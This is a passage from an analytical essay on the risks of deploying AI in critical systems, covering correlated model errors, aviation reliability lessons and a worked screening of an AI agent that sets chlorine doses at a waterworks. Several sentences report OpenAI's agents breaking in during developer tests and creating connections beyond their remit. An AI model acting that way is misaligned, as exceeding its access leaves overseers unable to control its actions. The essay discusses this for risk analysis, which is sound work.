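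Forecasting results require more caution. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about real events and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which it contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. But an unexpected event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if the forecasters think differently. The human figures also come from different questions, so the gap may be smaller than it appears.

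In all these tests, every model gets the same question, but a hospital and a power company rarely give their models the same input. The models' errors are likely to coincide only when something reaches both, such as a false news report, an attack that works on many models, or a supplier's faulty update. Cloudflare's oversized file spread through its whole network in this way. The correlations show how badly a second model might perform as a backup in such cases, but not how often they will occur.

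Buying AI systems from two companies does not guarantee that they will fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that suppliers train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same earlier models. It recommends measuring how correlated the systems' failures are, and repeating the measurement whenever a model changes. Imperfect diversity can still be well worth having. The paper cites a study in which voting among three programs written by AI agents cut average failures from about 387 to 131.

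### What long service did for airliners

Large numbers can also make a technology safer. Regulators expect an airliner's critical systems to fail less than once in a billion hours of flight. Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, notes that a single test system would have to run without failure for more than 114,000 years to demonstrate this. Officially, engineers establish reliability instead by testing parts and calculating the probability that a part and its backup will both fail.

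Downer argues that these calculations cannot justify so much confidence, because no test matches real flight exactly. Engineers test whether an engine can survive hitting birds by firing freshly killed birds into it from a cannon, since thawed birds have lost moisture. They still disagree about which species to use, how many birds to fire, and how fast. Birds also fly in flocks, so a strike on one engine makes a strike on the other more likely. Yet airliners have been about as reliable as the calculations predicted.

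Downer's explanation is that the industry relies more on experience than on the calculations. Airlines fly thousands of nearly identical aircraft almost continuously, which reveals rare faults. Investigators study each failure closely, and manufacturers change the basic design so slowly that old lessons still apply. After two Comet airliners broke up in the 1950s, investigators learned that rectangular windows caused cracks at the corners, and airliners have had rounded windows ever since. Manufacturers adopted electronic flight controls and new composite materials only after military aircraft had used them for decades.

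In the formula, experience lowers *f* and *q* as *N* grows. Doubling the number of aircraft reduces the total risk only if the lessons learned more than halve *f* × *q*. Nuclear reactors have not had the same benefit, because there are too few of them and their designs vary too much. Downer thinks engineers have to start almost from the beginning to make a fundamentally different design, such as the supersonic Concorde, equally reliable.

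This suggests that the same benefit will be hard to gain with fast-changing AI where it is most needed. If a supplier replaces a model every six months, about 230,000 copies would have to run day and night to accumulate a billion hours in that time, which might be possible for a popular chatbot. Fifty deployments in power grids would accumulate only about 220,000 hours. If none of them had a serious accident, we could be 95 percent confident only that the average rate is below one accident per deployment every eight years or so. The chatbot's record would be a poor substitute for experience in power grids, because drafting letters does not test how a model behaves when a transmission line fails.

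AI has some advantages over aircraft. Companies can record everything an agent does and send a correction to every copy within hours. Waymo's cars have driven more than 270 million driverless miles, which shows that a company can gain a great deal of experience on one narrow task. An operator of a critical system could follow the aviation industry by keeping one model for years and adopting a new one only after long use elsewhere. The operator would then forgo better models, and might have to live with known flaws that the supplier has fixed only in newer versions.

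A good safety record also takes continued effort to maintain. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, apparently because workers had left out bolts. Downer, in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, found this ominous because a missing bolt is the kind of simple mistake that ordinary checks should catch. He suspects that Boeing had become less willing to make the costly choices behind its earlier reliability.

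### Whether AI is slow to enter high-stakes systems

The tightly coupled class might stay small for a long time. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that safety concerns and regulation slow the spread of AI where mistakes could do serious harm. They had reviewed about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, and most relied on decades-old statistical methods. They also argue that a system has to perform well in less important work before anyone trusts it with consequential decisions.

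If they are right, *N* grows slowly exactly where *q* is high, and operators have time to learn from early mistakes. But one of their examples shows how a faulty system can still be deployed. A tool that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned to use several signs, including whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. The tool passed its tests because they did not resemble real use, which is Downer's objection to relying on tests.

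Their argument also explicitly leaves out military AI, which is a large gap. Maas considered war one of the settings where competition makes slowing down hardest, so slow adoption in hospitals is little reassurance about weapons.

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI's risks came mainly from deployment rather than development. They revised this view in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, September 2026), writing that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models. They also wrote that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity.

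Developers' tests, such as those that led to the break-in by OpenAI's agents, need their own class in the formula. In this class, *N* is small, *f* is high if the tests run with fewer safeguards, and *q* depends on what the agents can reach. Slow adoption by hospitals and power companies does not reduce the risk from these tests.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think most of their view has held up. They note that the agents' misbehaviour became public while it was far from causing serious harm, and say known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. They also expect extra spending on control to be more effective than extra spending on alignment, which means training models to act as their developers and users intend. In the formula, alignment mainly lowers *f* and control mainly lowers *q*. Halving either halves the risk, so the better investment depends on which is cheaper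 to halve. Better alignment has the advantage of reaching every deployment of a model at once, while each operator must install and maintain its own controls.

### Screening one proposed deployment

A regulator or company could use the formula to screen a proposal, even without knowing *q*. In the following example, whose details and numbers are invented, a water company wants an AI agent to set the chlorine dose at a treatment works.

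| Step | What to find out | Finding at the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The worst harm possible and the number of people in reach | Unsafe water for 300,000 people |
| Complexity | Which parts could affect each other, including by accident | One chlorine sensor supplies both the agent and the alarm, and the agent also controls the pumps |
| Coupling | Time until harm, compared with time to notice and correct a mistake | Water reaches homes after six hours, but the test for bacteria takes a day |
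| Shared dependencies | What else would fail at the same time | 200 waterworks use the same model and receive updates on the same night |
| Number | The total for all similar deployments | See the calculation below |

The screening starts with hazard because only that step can end it early. If the worst possible result were a late water bill, the company could rely on its ordinary checks. A low score for complexity or coupling should not end the screening, since the failure of a simple system, such as a dam, can kill thousands of people.

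The complexity step shows that one faulty sensor could both mislead the agent and silence the alarm. A second sensor that only the alarm uses would fix this. The danger of letting the agent control the pumps is harder to spot. If it pumps faster when electricity is cheap, the chlorine has less time to kill bacteria, so a decision about cost changes the dose the water needs. The company could leave the pumps under separate control.

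The water takes six hours to reach homes, which is too little slack if operators rely on the bacteria test to find a mistake. People will have been drinking the water for 18 hours by the time the result arrives. The second sensor helps with this too, because it could raise an alarm within minutes. Operators also need to be able to stop the supply and set the dose by hand.

Suppose that each works has ten initiating failures a year and that one in a million becomes a catastrophe. The 200 works together would have 0.002 catastrophes a year. If a faulty update also reached all of them once in ten years, with a one-in-20 chance of causing a catastrophe, it would add 0.005 a year, more than all the separate failures combined. Sending each update to five works two weeks before the rest might catch nine in ten faulty updates, which would cut the added risk to about 0.0005 a year. No water company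 could arrange this alone, so the regulator would have to arrange it with the supplier.

Based on these findings, the regulator could approve the agent on four conditions: a separate alarm sensor, separate pump control, dose limits that the agent cannot change, and staged updates.

### Mistakes the screening could make

The calculation is less precise than it looks. If *q* could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 million, the 200 works could have a catastrophe anywhere from once in five years to once in 50,000 years. The results can be used to compare remedies under the same assumptions, but not to prove that the plan is safe.

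The screening could also miss an ordinary fault, such as the Patriot's clock error at Dhahran, so the regulator still needs test results and user complaints. And the hazard step could wrongly clear a deployment that is harmless alone but dangerous when a million copies fail together. For widely used products, the regulator should check for shared dependencies before accepting that the hazard is low.

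Ratings go out of date as well. Staff may stop practising manual dosing, or a manager may connect the agent to the billing system. An AI agent could also create a connection itself, as OpenAI's agents did. The company should repeat the screening after any major change and test from time to time what the agent can actually reach.

Finally, the screening could lead the regulator to reject a system that is safer than the one it would replace. Suppose tired operators make 40 dosing mistakes a year, the agent would make 10, and each mistake is equally dangerous. Refusing the agent would leave the city with four times the risk from such mistakes. The regulator should apply the same five steps to the existing arrangement before deciding.
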